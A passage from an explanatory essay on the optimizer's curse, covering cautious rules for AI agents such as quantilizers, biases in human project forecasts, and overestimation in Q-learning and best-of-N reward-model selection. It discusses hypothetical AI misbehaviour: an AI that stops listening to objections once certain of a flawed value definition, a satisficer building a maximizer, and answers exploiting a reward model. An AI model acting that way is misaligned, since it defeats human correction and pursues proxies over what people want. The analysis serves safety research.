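The agent's prior doesn't have to be calibrated, but it must give some probability to the true world-model and to the imaginary variants. The less it gives them, the more pessimistic the agent must be. Nobody could run the agent in a complex environment, because the calculation is intractable. The precedent rule also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent that would never cause a new kind of disaster would never produce a new kind of cure either. The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's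 examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to favour the better action.

### Limiting how hard the agent searches

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that doesn't require the agent to know where its estimates are unreliable. She had in mind an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then her employer. Her *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random.

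The rule limits harm that the estimates leave out. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a and h(a) its hidden harm, which is never negative. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so it has to scale their probabilities up by 1/q to make them add to one. It therefore takes each action with probability at most p(a)/q, and its expected harm is at most

Σ p(a)h(a)/q.

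A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. Suppose the base distribution is the decisions of a trader who would cause a crash once in 100,000 decisions. A quantilizer with q at 1% would cause one at most once in 1,000 decisions, whereas an agent that maximizes profit might cause one every time if crashes were profitable.

No other rule that uses the same base distribution can have a better guarantee than the quantilizer for the same estimated value. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a rule gives any action more than 1/q times its base probability, all the hidden harm could lie in that action. Among the rules that stay within this limit, the quantilizer gets the highest estimated value because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows. An agent that subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and then takes the highest-scoring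 action has no such guarantee, since it can still choose the same harmful action every time.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the choice of q matters. An AI system can give three answers, with base probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed scoring method estimates them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rare third answer is therefore the worst but has the highest estimate. A quantilizer would give these results:

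| q | Chance of the worst answer | Average estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

When q is 100%, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. Moderate selection improves on this, but harder selection eventually makes the result much worse, even though the average estimate rises with every row of the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this objection to quantilizers in general. Performance seems to improve as q is lowered, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

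The 1/q guarantee can also fail if people sometimes do good that the estimates leave out, such as maintaining equipment, because a quantilizer may stop doing it. *When to use quantilization* points out that if hidden effects can be very good as well as very bad, only imitation is safe. The guarantee also weakens when the agent quantilizes repeatedly. If q is 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution. Quantilizing once over whole plans would keep the factor at ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers an efficient algorithm for decisions with many steps, but it relies on an assumption about how the harms from those steps are related.

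### Satisficing

MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficer relies less on extreme estimates than a maximizer does, so the optimizer's curse affects it less. Suppose a satisficer looks at the ten actions from the earlier example in random order and takes the first with an estimate above 8. It picks a bad action about 30% of the time, and its choice is worth about 1 on average. That is much better than the naive optimizer's result, but much worse than the lower-bound rule's.

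The result depends on a modest threshold. If the satisficer required an estimate above 50, none of the good actions would realistically qualify, and it would accept only bad ones. A satisficer that raises its threshold in response to high estimates therefore behaves much like a naive optimizer.

### Separate evaluation

An agent can also choose with one set of data, or one judge, and estimate the value of its choice with another. This corrects the forecast if the new errors are unbiased and independent of the old ones, but it doesn't change the choice. For example, a company can ask someone who took no part in selecting a project to make a second forecast for it. Double Q-learning, a method for training AI systems, uses the same idea.

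The new estimate corrects the stated value of the option but not the choice, which the agent has already made. If the agent gets its second set of data by splitting the first, the choice becomes worse. In the earlier example with ten options, where true values and noise both had a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option was worth 1.09 on average. If the agent chooses with half its data, the standard deviation of the noise rises to 1.41 and the chosen option is worth only 0.89 on average. Separate evaluation can improve the choice only if the agent acts on the second estimate, for example by rejecting a winner that now looks worse than doing nothing.

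Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, developed a correction that doesn't require splitting the data. If an agent uses the same observations to choose a decision with a low average loss and then to evaluate it, the decision looks better on those data than it really is. Their criterion estimates this bias from how far each observation moves the decision and how much that movement changes the loss at the same observation, then adds the estimate to the measured loss.

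For example, a shop decides how many loaves to bake, and its cost is the squared difference between that number and the number customers want. Demand has a variance of 100, and the shop has records for ten days. Average demand over those days is the number that minimises the cost on the records. With that number, the cost averages 90 on the recorded days but 110 on future days, because the shop has only an estimate of mean demand. The criterion's correction averages 18, which raises the forecast to 108. The remaining error shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of recorded days, n, grows.

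This correction can also help an agent choose between decision methods. Iyengar and colleagues tested it on a problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, in which an investor had to decide how strongly to guard against errors in the data. The uncorrected estimates made every setting look too good, and a standard method that splits the data into five parts made them look too bad. The corrected estimates were accurate enough to identify the best setting. The correction requires an objective that changes smoothly with the decision, so it doesn't directly apply to picking one project from a list.

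### Staying with a familiar option

If the agent knows the value d of a default, such as doing nothing or continuing a familiar treatment, it can require other options to clear a margin:

V − zσ > d.

This is the lower-bound rule with one option whose noise is zero. The margin has to grow with the number of actions. Suppose again that every available action is worth −1, the noise is 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. With a margin of 1.64, which is right for a single option, at least one harmful action passes about 12% of the time when there are 30 and about 98% of the time when there are 1,000. With the margins from the table of z values, 2.93 for 30 actions and 3.88 for 1,000, the chance is about 0.1% or less.

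A simpler formula gives a similar margin. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on pessimism in choosing among a language model's answers, cites a classical result that the highest of N independent standard normal errors averages at most √(2 ln N). If the errors have standard deviation σ, a margin of σ√(2 ln N) is therefore at least as large as the expected disappointment. This margin grows slowly with the number of options, from 3.7σ for 1,000 to 5.3σ for a million.

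But it can be hard to tell how many options the agent has searched. Arbital points out that an agent may improve a single plan by many small steps without listing the alternatives. It is still selecting from a large set, so a margin based only on the plans it wrote down will be too small.

### What caution costs

A margin that blocks harmful actions also blocks good ones. If an action's true value is 1 and its estimate has a standard error of 1, the estimate clears the 1.64 margin for a single option 26% of the time, but clears the 2.93 margin for a list of thirty only 3% of the time. The agent can block fewer good actions by collecting more data on the leading options, since the margin is proportional to the standard error. Without more data, the right margin depends on how much worse a harmful action is than a missed opportunity, which is not part of the 95% guarantee.

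Caution can also do harm if the agent wrongly treats inaction as safe. Suppose a patient will certainly get worse without treatment, and that outcome is worth −10. A treatment has an estimated value of −2 with noise of 3. With z at 2, its lower bound is −8, which is better than −10, so a pessimistic doctor who compares treatment with inaction should treat the patient. A doctor who treats only when the lower bound is above zero would let the patient get worse. If the value of inaction is uncertain too, the doctor should subtract a penalty for that uncertainty from it before comparing.

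The most extreme drawback of caution is paralysis. Arbital warns that an agent cautious enough never to underestimate a danger might never act. Its programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and a powerful search could find the flaws in their definition of "safe". One answer is Cohen and Hutter's mentor, whom the agent can follow while it learns. But their performance result applies only in the long run and gives no estimate of how long the agent will need help. They also cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

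### Searches that exploit the definition of caution

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a wide search will find the flaws in Bayesian corrections, and the same objection applies to cautious rules. In the earlier example with 10,000 options, the agent didn't know that one estimate in a thousand was ten times as noisy as the rest. A lower bound doesn't help, because the agent subtracts the same penalty from every option and so makes the same choices as before, which are worth about 0.3 on average. Requiring a margin over a default doesn't help either, because the misjudged estimates are high enough to clear any reasonable margin.

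A quantilizer does much better. If its base distribution gives every option the same chance and q is 1%, it picks at random from the top 100 options. Only about four of these are misjudged, so it averages 1.8. With no misjudged options, it would average 1.9 and the naive optimizer would average 2.7. The quantilizer gives up some value when the estimates are sound in return for losing little when a few are badly wrong.

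Yudkowsky also argues against rules that rely on the agent's own uncertainty. Suppose programmers define human values in terms of what human brains want, and the definition is subtly wrong. At first the AI system knows little about brains, so it is cautious and treats human objections as evidence. Later it learns exactly what the definition implies, for example that it should give people heroin, and its uncertainty disappears. It then has no reason to be cautious or to listen, although the definition is as wrong as before. A lower bound would fail too, because σ would fall to zero while the error remained.

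How much an agent should limit its search depends on how large the errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results showing that selecting ever harder on a flawed measure remains useful if very large true values are more common than very large errors. As large errors become relatively more common, further selection becomes useless and can eventually do harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers cases in which true value rises to a single peak and then falls as the agent selects harder. An agent could find the peak by adjusting how hard it selects, which partly answers the objection that q is a dangerous parameter, but it needs some reliable evidence of true value to do this.

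*Goodness estimate biaser* (Yudkowsky, 2016) nevertheless treats limited optimization and conservative strategies as possible ways to reduce overestimation. Yudkowsky adds on Arbital that a form of limited optimization that usually works could prevent much of the damage, even though a strong search might find a loophole in it.

Delegation is one such loophole. A satisficer might build a maximizer because that is an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. How well this works depends on how rare delegation is. With q at 1% and delegation ranked highest, a quantilizer will delegate 10% of the time if people would hand a task to a maximizer once in 1,000 decisions, and every time if they would do it once in 100.

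## People and organisations: honest selection or motivated optimism

When a project earns less than a company promised, outsiders often look for a motive. The managers may have wanted the project to succeed so much that they misjudged it, which psychologists call *motivated optimism*. Or they may have known more accurate figures and hidden them. The optimizer's curse offers a third, innocent explanation. All three predict disappointment with the chosen project, but they differ in what they predict about the rejected options, what people believed before choosing, and whether the error depends on what those people had at stake.

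### Chosen and assigned options

One way to separate the explanations is to compare options people chose with options assigned to them. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, 2018) made this comparison in four studies with students and managers. *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes one of the experiments. Participants looked at listing sheets for six recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They overestimated the price of the house they picked, compared with their estimates for single houses that the researchers assigned at random.

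The assigned houses rule out a general habit of guessing too high, which would have inflated those estimates too. Wishful thinking is also an unlikely cause, because the sales were already over and participants were not deciding whether to buy. Other experiments used job candidates' scores and jars of money. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants were generally unbiased when they judged options independently, but overestimated the top option in a set, even when they had information that directly signalled each option's value.

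The overestimate was larger when the options' true values were close together, when people were less certain about them, and when there were more options. The mathematics of the curse predicts all three effects.

Another experiment tested the theory that people raise their estimate of an option after choosing it, to reassure themselves that they chose well. Tong and colleagues found that participants overestimated the houses they later chose even before choosing them, when they had no decision to justify. Justification may still add to the error after the choice. One could measure this by asking the same person for an estimate before and after choosing, since selection alone gives no reason for the second estimate to be higher.

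The timing doesn't rule out every kind of motivated reasoning, because someone may privately favour a house before announcing a choice. But the timing, the unbiased estimates for single houses and the effect of the number of options together make a strong case that people can become overoptimistic simply by failing to allow for selection.

Other experiments show that motivated optimism also exists. UniDistance's *the evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* summarises a 2022 study in which participants received information about their own rank. They interpreted it optimistically if they didn't expect to learn their true rank soon, but neutrally if they did. In a 2024 study, people updated their beliefs about their performance on an intelligence test more optimistically when the researchers made the result more important to their self-image. Participants who received bad news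 played down the result's importance. Selection cannot easily explain these findings, because when people learn the truth doesn't affect the noise in an estimate or the number of options.

### Product launches and complicated information

Overestimating a house price in an experiment does little harm, but a company that overestimates demand will make too much of its product. The Tuck School of Business gives the example of a manager whose demand forecasts for five possible products range from 35,000 to 58,000 units. She sensibly launches the one with the highest forecast, but then plans production, financing and marketing as if she will sell 58,000.

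Feiler and Tong (2022) studied this sequence of decisions in *From Noise to Bias*, using a model and five experiments. In their account, two kinds of noise affect a forecast. The information about a product is an imperfect guide to demand, and people make random errors in interpreting it. People use their interpretation as the forecast, without allowing enough for either kind of noise. Their forecasts are unbiased for products considered in isolation but too high for the products they decide to launch.

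To test this, Feiler and Tong made the information more complicated without changing its content. A perfect Bayesian would have drawn the same conclusions from both versions. With the complicated version, people made noisier forecasts and were more overconfident about the products they chose. Selection would produce this pattern, but complicated information may also leave more room for wishful interpretation. The unbiased forecasts for isolated products are better evidence against wishful thinking.

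Feiler and Tong also found that under certain conditions a company can earn more by launching a random product than by letting people choose. To see how, suppose a company must launch one of five products. Units cost $6 to make and sell for $10, and unsold units are worthless. Demand averages 100 units per product, the company's forecasts have noise of 20, and it makes as many units as it forecasts.

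| Standard deviation of true demand | Average profit from a random product | Average profit from the product with the highest forecast | The same product, with production set by an independent second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $320 | $259 | $320 |
| 10 | $320 | $290 | $341 |
| 20 | $320 | $352 | $386 |

If all five products would sell equally well, choosing by forecast gains the company nothing and leads it to make about 23 units too many on average. Random selection avoids this excess, because the forecast for a random product is as likely to be too low as too high. Choosing by forecast is better once the standard deviation of true demand exceeds about 15. Even then, the company would do better to choose by the original forecasts and set production by new ones.

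In the experiments, a second independent forecast for the chosen product substantially reduced the overconfidence, even when both people had the same information. The second forecast helped because two people make different random errors in interpreting the data, and the second person's errors did not influence the choice. An agent that repeats the same analysis on the same data gains nothing, as noted earlier. A second forecaster also cannot correct a flaw in the data, such as an unrepresentative customer survey.

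A second forecast from someone without a stake in the product is a good remedy for both bad luck and wishful thinking in the original forecast. But it is a poor way to tell the two apart, because it would be lower than the original in either case.

### Reading neutral evidence as support

Smith and Winkler described a curse in which the noise comes before the choice and does not depend on it. People may also change how they interpret new evidence once one option is in the lead, which psychologists call *information distortion*. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) tested whether it makes entrepreneurs overconfident in *When deciding creates overconfidence*.

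The researchers recruited entrepreneurs at networking events in South Korea and the United States and asked them to consider a hypothetical venture, either a laundry additive or a surface coating for wooden furniture. Participants read an introduction, then four items about distribution, market size, production and promotion. The researchers had pretested and rewritten these items until they favoured neither accepting nor rejecting the venture. After each item, participants rated how attractive it made the venture and how likely they were to commit.

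The 68 entrepreneurs in the analysis rated items on a scale from 1 to 9, and an unbiased reader should have rated every item at about 5. The entrepreneurs shifted their ratings toward whichever decision they already favoured by 1.43 points on average, about 35% of the possible distortion. During the process, their average confidence in the leading decision rose from 31 to 53, where 100 meant certainty. Those who were more confident distorted the next items more, and greater distortion was followed by greater confidence. Earlier studies found distortions of about 15% among physicians and auditors, 20% among sales representatives and 31% among mock jurors.

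Boyle and colleagues attribute the distortion to a desire for consistent beliefs rather than a desire for the venture to be good. Their evidence is that entrepreneurs who leaned toward rejecting the venture tended to read neutral facts as further reasons to reject it. A separate measure of general optimism about business opportunities had no detectable relationship with the distortion. Participants also seemed unaware of the distortion, since those who reported more bias had not distorted the evidence more.

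Selection can inflate the estimate for the chosen option even when the agent reads every piece of evidence fairly. With distortion, an option's lead changes how the person reads the evidence. More data usually weaken the optimizer's curse by reducing noise, but a person who distorts evidence can become more confident with each additional neutral item. Selection makes people overestimate what they choose, while distortion makes them too certain that they chose correctly. Since people often stop looking for information once they feel confident, distortion can lead them to skip a worthwhile check.

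The results have limits. Boyle and colleagues excluded 31 of the 99 entrepreneurs who completed the task, including 12 who were certain after reading only the introduction and 15 who found the venture unrealistic (some met more than one criterion). Of the 68 who remained, 20 made a final decision that conflicted with the preference they had just stated. Those who accepted the venture also showed more distortion than those who rejected it (1.93 points versus 0.72), which might suggest some attraction to the venture itself. When the researchers removed people whose final decisions seemed unreliable, the gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant.

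Some of the rise in confidence may also have been reasonable. The researchers had asked participants how likely they were to commit, given that more information might arrive. After each neutral item, fewer items remain that could change a person's mind, so someone who leans one way becomes more likely to end up there. This doesn't explain the slanted ratings of the items themselves, which are the more direct evidence of bias.

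The remedies for distortion also differ from those for selection. Boyle and colleagues suggest looking at all the evidence at once, rating each item before comparing options, arguing against one's own preference, and working with someone who prefers a different option. In an earlier experiment, groups of four business students showed little distortion as long as their members disagreed about which option was best. A person who followed all this advice would read the evidence more fairly, but would still overrate the highest of several noisy estimates.

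### Learning only from projects that went ahead

In a 1988 survey that Boyle and colleagues cite, a third of entrepreneurs were certain that their business would succeed, but only 11% were certain that a similar business would. Such a gap could arise without vanity. In Van den Steen's model, people have differing priors and start the businesses whose chances they overrate. People may also learn about business from a biased sample.

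*Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) models investors who don't know how well their impression of a project predicts its return. They look up past projects that give them the same impression and invest if those earned more than they cost, but they can only look up projects that somebody carried out.

In a version of his example, half of all possible businesses are lucrative and return 100, while the rest return 0. Opening any business costs 60. A lucrative business looks good to half of investors and medium to the rest, while a worthless one looks bad to half and medium to the rest. Investors form their impressions independently.

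A business that looks medium has an even chance of being lucrative, so it returns 50 on average and isn't worth opening. If everyone else knows this and opens only businesses that look good to them, all existing businesses will be lucrative. A newcomer who studies the existing businesses that look medium to her will find that every one returned 100, so she will open one that looks medium and lose 10 on average.

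If all investors learn in this way, some worthless businesses open too, and the record becomes less misleading. Medium-looking businesses in the record now return 67 on average, which is still above the cost of 60, so investors keep opening them and losing money. Well-informed investors make the problem worse for newcomers because they keep failures out of the record.

These investors trust real data but fail to allow for the projects missing from it. In the model, this mistake is enough to cause systematic overinvestment, even though no investor is motivated to believe that a project is good. The model doesn't measure how often real investors reason this way. The overinvestment would disappear if all investors had the same impression of each project, because investors consulting the record would then see each project as the people who approved it did.

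### The dispute over infrastructure costs

The best-known argument about motive concerns roads, railways and other public works, which often cost more than planners forecast and attract fewer users. In a series of papers, including one from 2002 subtitled "Error or Lie?", the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues attributed this to *strategic misrepresentation*, in which promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to get projects approved. They also blame *optimism bias*, a sincere tendency to expect things to go well.

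Flyvbjerg argued in 2009 that if the forecasts were honest mistakes, their errors should be distributed more evenly around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, replied that this would be true of all the projects planners consider, but not of those they build. In their model, a project has a true value μ and a forecast value V, and it is more likely to go ahead if V is high. Other influences, such as politics, can also affect the decision. Their main result is that

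E[V − μ | the project goes ahead] > 0.

To see why, take a group of projects with the same true value and the same political support. A project in this group goes ahead only if its forecast error is above some cut-off. If the errors average zero across the whole group, those above the cut-off average more than zero. The same is true for every other group, so the completed projects disappoint on average.

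The argument needs a stronger assumption than Eliasson and Fosgerau state. They require only that errors average zero over all projects combined. Forecasts corrected by Bayesian shrinkage also meet this condition, but projects chosen by them don't disappoint on average. The result holds if errors average zero at each level of true value, as they do for the unbiased estimates in Smith and Winkler's theorem. We should therefore expect overruns if planners use honest forecasts without correcting them, but not in every case where forecasts influence decisions.

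Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated the size of the effect using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest ratio of forecast benefits to forecast costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast, and their benefits were overestimated by a similar proportion. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to around 30%.

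Stronger competition made the bias worse. With errors of 40% and only one project in ten selected, costs were almost 40% above forecast. A review of 21 studies of actual projects had found average overruns between 0 and 50%, so selection alone can produce overruns of a realistic size. The simulation doesn't show that selection caused the actual overruns, because Eliasson and Fosgerau assumed the size of the errors and had no data on both forecasts and outcomes for a full set of selected and rejected projects.

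Critics could object that politicians often ignore cost-benefit analysis, and some studies have found that it has little influence on which projects go ahead. Eliasson and Fosgerau respond that money is scarce, so forecast costs almost always matter. Planners also drop many ideas based on rough guesses, before anyone publishes a forecast. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the rejected ideas may leave no record.

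They suggest one test that needs data only on completed projects. If selection explains the inflated forecasts, the inflation should be greatest for the projects that turn out worst, because a poor project would be approved only if its forecast were much too high. But lying could produce the same pattern, since the promoters of poor projects have the most reason to exaggerate.

Eliasson and Fosgerau also reject Flyvbjerg's conclusion that such errors make cost-benefit analysis worthless. In their simulations, the selected projects had much higher benefit-cost ratios than projects chosen at random, even when forecasts were very noisy.

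On deception, they claim to have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, reports that two other critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, called Flyvbjerg's research "akin to being fake news" and said that no evidence supported delusion and deception as the main causes. That is a stronger claim than the selection argument justifies. Persistent overruns also give some support to Flyvbjerg's suspicions, because an honest agency that keeps underestimating could add a margin to its forecasts.

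### Swedish projects from first plan to final cost

A later study, *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024), shows how much the size of an overrun depends on which forecast one uses. It covered all 276 projects in Sweden's national plans that finished between 2004 and 2022. The final cost was on average only 4% above the estimate the government had at final approval, and the median overrun was 1%. Overruns varied widely between projects, with a standard deviation of 22%.

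Cost estimates had risen much more before that point. Eliasson tracked projects that entered the national plan from 2010 onward and found that estimates rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first inclusion and its readiness for construction. The increase was 20% or less for half of the projects and less than 50% for three quarters, so a minority with very large increases accounts for much of the average. These figures are adjusted for the general rise in construction costs.

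The accuracy of the late estimates is evidence against a general habit of understating costs up to the moment of decision. But it doesn't show that selection is unimportant, because the government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan. Projects are in effect chosen early, when estimates are roughest, so little selection is left at the final decision to bias the forecasts.

The 60% rise does not measure the optimizer's curse either. The most common change in cost was close to zero, and Eliasson takes this to suggest that early estimates describe the most likely cost. When a few projects become much more expensive, the most likely cost is lower than the average cost. Suppose nine projects in ten cost 100 and the tenth costs 500. A planner who forecasts 100 for each will usually be right, but the average cost will be 140. The planner is not trying to deceive anyone, and the forecasts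 would be too low on average even if every project went ahead.

The projects also change. Planners add features, and landowners or local authorities can demand expensive concessions for their cooperation because they know the government is unlikely to cancel. Eliasson calls the underlying problem *lock-in*: an early decision becomes irreversible in practice before anyone knows the costs. Lock-in can turn an innocent error into a bad action, because a project that looked worthwhile at its original price may go ahead even if it isn't worthwhile at the new one.

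Eliasson, who is affiliated with the Swedish Transport Administration, doubts that the agency has much reason to misstate the costs of the projects it plans, because its budget depends on total government funding and not on the estimates for particular projects. He thinks outside promoters do have an incentive to exaggerate, especially since the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail.

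Eliasson concludes that the cause of the early underestimates matters less than the remedy, which is to investigate more projects than the country can afford and cancel those that turn out to be poor. Considering more projects would normally make the curse worse, but here planners would make their final choice using much more accurate estimates. The remedy would also discourage lying, since promoters would gain less from a false early estimate if planners checked it later. Norway introduced outside reviews of early cost estimates, and a study Eliasson cites found that overruns fell sharply. This is good evidence for the reviews, but it doesn't show much about motive, because reviewers can catch honest mistakes as well as lies.

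### Evidence of motive in a record of broken promises

A list of completed projects that fell short of their forecasts doesn't by itself show that anyone lied or engaged in wishful thinking, but the size of the shortfall can sometimes rule out selection as the only cause. If an agency picks one of ten projects using unbiased estimates with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected overestimate is at most 1.54 times the standard deviation of those errors, however much the projects differ. With a standard deviation of 10%, selection can explain an average overestimate of up to about 15%. If the agency overestimates its chosen projects by 40% on average over many decisions, something else must be wrong. The cause could be deception, optimism or a faulty forecasting method, or the errors could vary more than the agency thinks.

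Forecasts for options that the agency did not choose are more informative. If they are accurate on average and only the forecasts for chosen options are too optimistic, selection is the likely cause. Rejected roads have no final cost to compare with the forecast, so the closest substitute is a project that went ahead for reasons unrelated to its forecast, like the houses that Tong and colleagues assigned at random. Projects that a government forces into a plan before any assessment are a weaker substitute, because they often have powerful promoters whose exaggeration could explain an overrun.

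Proving deception requires evidence that people stated figures they did not believe. An internal estimate well above the published cost would be strong evidence if both covered the same project at the same date. It would be evidence of motivated optimism if forecasts became more optimistic as the forecaster's stake grew while the information stayed the same, as beliefs did in the experiments on self-image.

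Honest selection and motivated optimism can operate at once, and picking the highest estimate favours people who exaggerate. Suppose ten promoters propose equally good projects, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. If nine are honest and the tenth adds one standard deviation to his estimate, his chance of being chosen rises from 10% to about 34%. An agency that always picks the highest estimate will fund exaggerators more often than their share of promoters would predict, even if it doesn't want to be deceived and most promoters are honest.

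## Selection errors in trained AI systems

Researchers can rarely find out what a company's rejected projects would have been worth, so they have trouble separating the effect of selection from wishful thinking. With an AI system, they can record every estimate, repeat the choice thousands of times and measure what the chosen options were worth.

### Q-learning

The clearest case is Q-learning, a method for training a system by trial and error that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When it takes an action, it receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. It then moves its old estimate toward a target:

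target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent therefore uses its highest estimate both to choose an action and to forecast what that action will earn, as the naive optimizer does.

Suppose the new situation offers three actions that are each truly worth 10, and the agent estimates them at 8, 9 and 13. These estimates are right on average. If the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, the action that led here is truly worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Suppose the agent already estimates it at 10. But the target is 1 + 0.9 × 13 = 12.7, so an agent that moves its estimate halfway toward the target raises it from the correct 10 to 11.35.

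That inflated estimate then enters the targets for earlier situations, so the error spreads backward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives a formula for a single step. If m actions are equally good and the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. For the 18 actions of an Atari game console, that is 0.89. In a long chain of situations with fresh errors of this size at every step and a γ of 0.99, the overestimate would reach about 8.5 after ten steps and approach 89 over many more. In practice, averaging over many updates makes the errors smaller, but the remaining ones still add up to an overestimate.

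Picking the highest estimate can overestimate value even when the errors aren't random. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave a program the exact values of ten equally good actions in some situations and had it fit a curve for each action to estimate its value in the others. The curves were wrong in different places, so the highest of the ten estimates was too high almost everywhere.

### Separating the choice from the evaluation

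Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experiences. The agent uses one set to pick the action and the other to value it. Suppose the second set's estimates for the three actions are 11, 10 and 9. The agent still picks the third action using the first set, but the target is now 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, and the agent's estimate moves from 10 to 9.55. The new estimate is slightly too low, but next time it could as easily be too high, because the second set's errors did not affect the choice.

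In Q-learning, a more accurate forecast can also improve later choices, because the agent uses its forecast for one situation when ranking the actions that lead to it.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 49 Atari games. The standard system of the time, DQN, used a neural network to estimate the values, and it overestimated them in all 49. Their alternative, Double DQN, used the current network to choose the action and an older copy to evaluate it. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the median score was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply, which suggests that the overestimates were harming its play.

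Double DQN's correction did not help in every game. Its score on Centipede was about half of DQN's, and DQN already played Pong perfectly despite overestimating how well it would do. An agent that overestimates every action's value by the same amount still ranks the actions correctly.

An older copy of a network shares many of its errors, so it is a poor source of independent estimates. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN, which uses such a copy, still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. Training two sets of estimates that shared most of one network reduced the overestimation in 42 games, improved play in 47, and raised the average score, excluding extremes, by 31%.

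Separating the two sets further did not improve play. With two entirely separate networks, the agent often underestimated its prospects and scored 23% better than Double DQN instead of 31%. When each network also learned only from its own half of the data, estimates fell again and play became much worse. Some underestimation is expected because the first set sometimes picks an inferior action and the second set values it fairly, which makes the average target lower than the best action's value. The loss of skill instead occurs because each network has less to learn from.

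Systems that control continuous movements, such as those of a robot, often use another variant called clipped double Q-learning. The agent takes the lower of two estimates of the same action's value as its target, as Nagarajan and colleagues describe. If the two estimates are unbiased and have independent, normally distributed errors, the lower one is too low by 0.56σ on average, and the higher one is too high by the same amount. The method deliberately adds this downward bias to counter the upward bias from selection. In practice, the two networks that produce the estimates train on the same data, so their errors are correlated and the downward bias is smaller.

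### Best-of-N selection

A similar problem arises in *best-of-N* selection, where a language model writes N answers to a question, a *reward model* scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Developers usually train the reward model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Its score is an estimate of an answer's true value, and N is the number of options.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as N, the number of candidate answers, grows. Human judgments of so many answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, selected answers with those models, and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

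They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far selection shifts the distribution of answers away from what the language model normally writes. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. With d as its square root, the gold score of the chosen answer followed

R = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, and an unselected answer averages 0. The score rises until d = a/2b and then falls. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

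| Number of answers | d | Gold score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Throughout, the smaller reward model's own score for the selected answer kept rising. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe.

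The simplest form of the optimizer's curse predicts a gap between the two scores but not the decline. If the true scores and the errors follow independent bell curves, the shrinkage formula implies that the true score keeps rising with the estimate on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

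Because it uses a gold model, this experiment also tests only one kind of error. A real reward model learns from people's judgments, which may themselves be a flawed guide to what those people want.

### When more answers hurt

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail to pick a good answer from N candidates when N is large. Suppose an answer's true quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The reward model scores 99 answers in 100 exactly right but gives a perfect score of 1 to the other, which is worthless.

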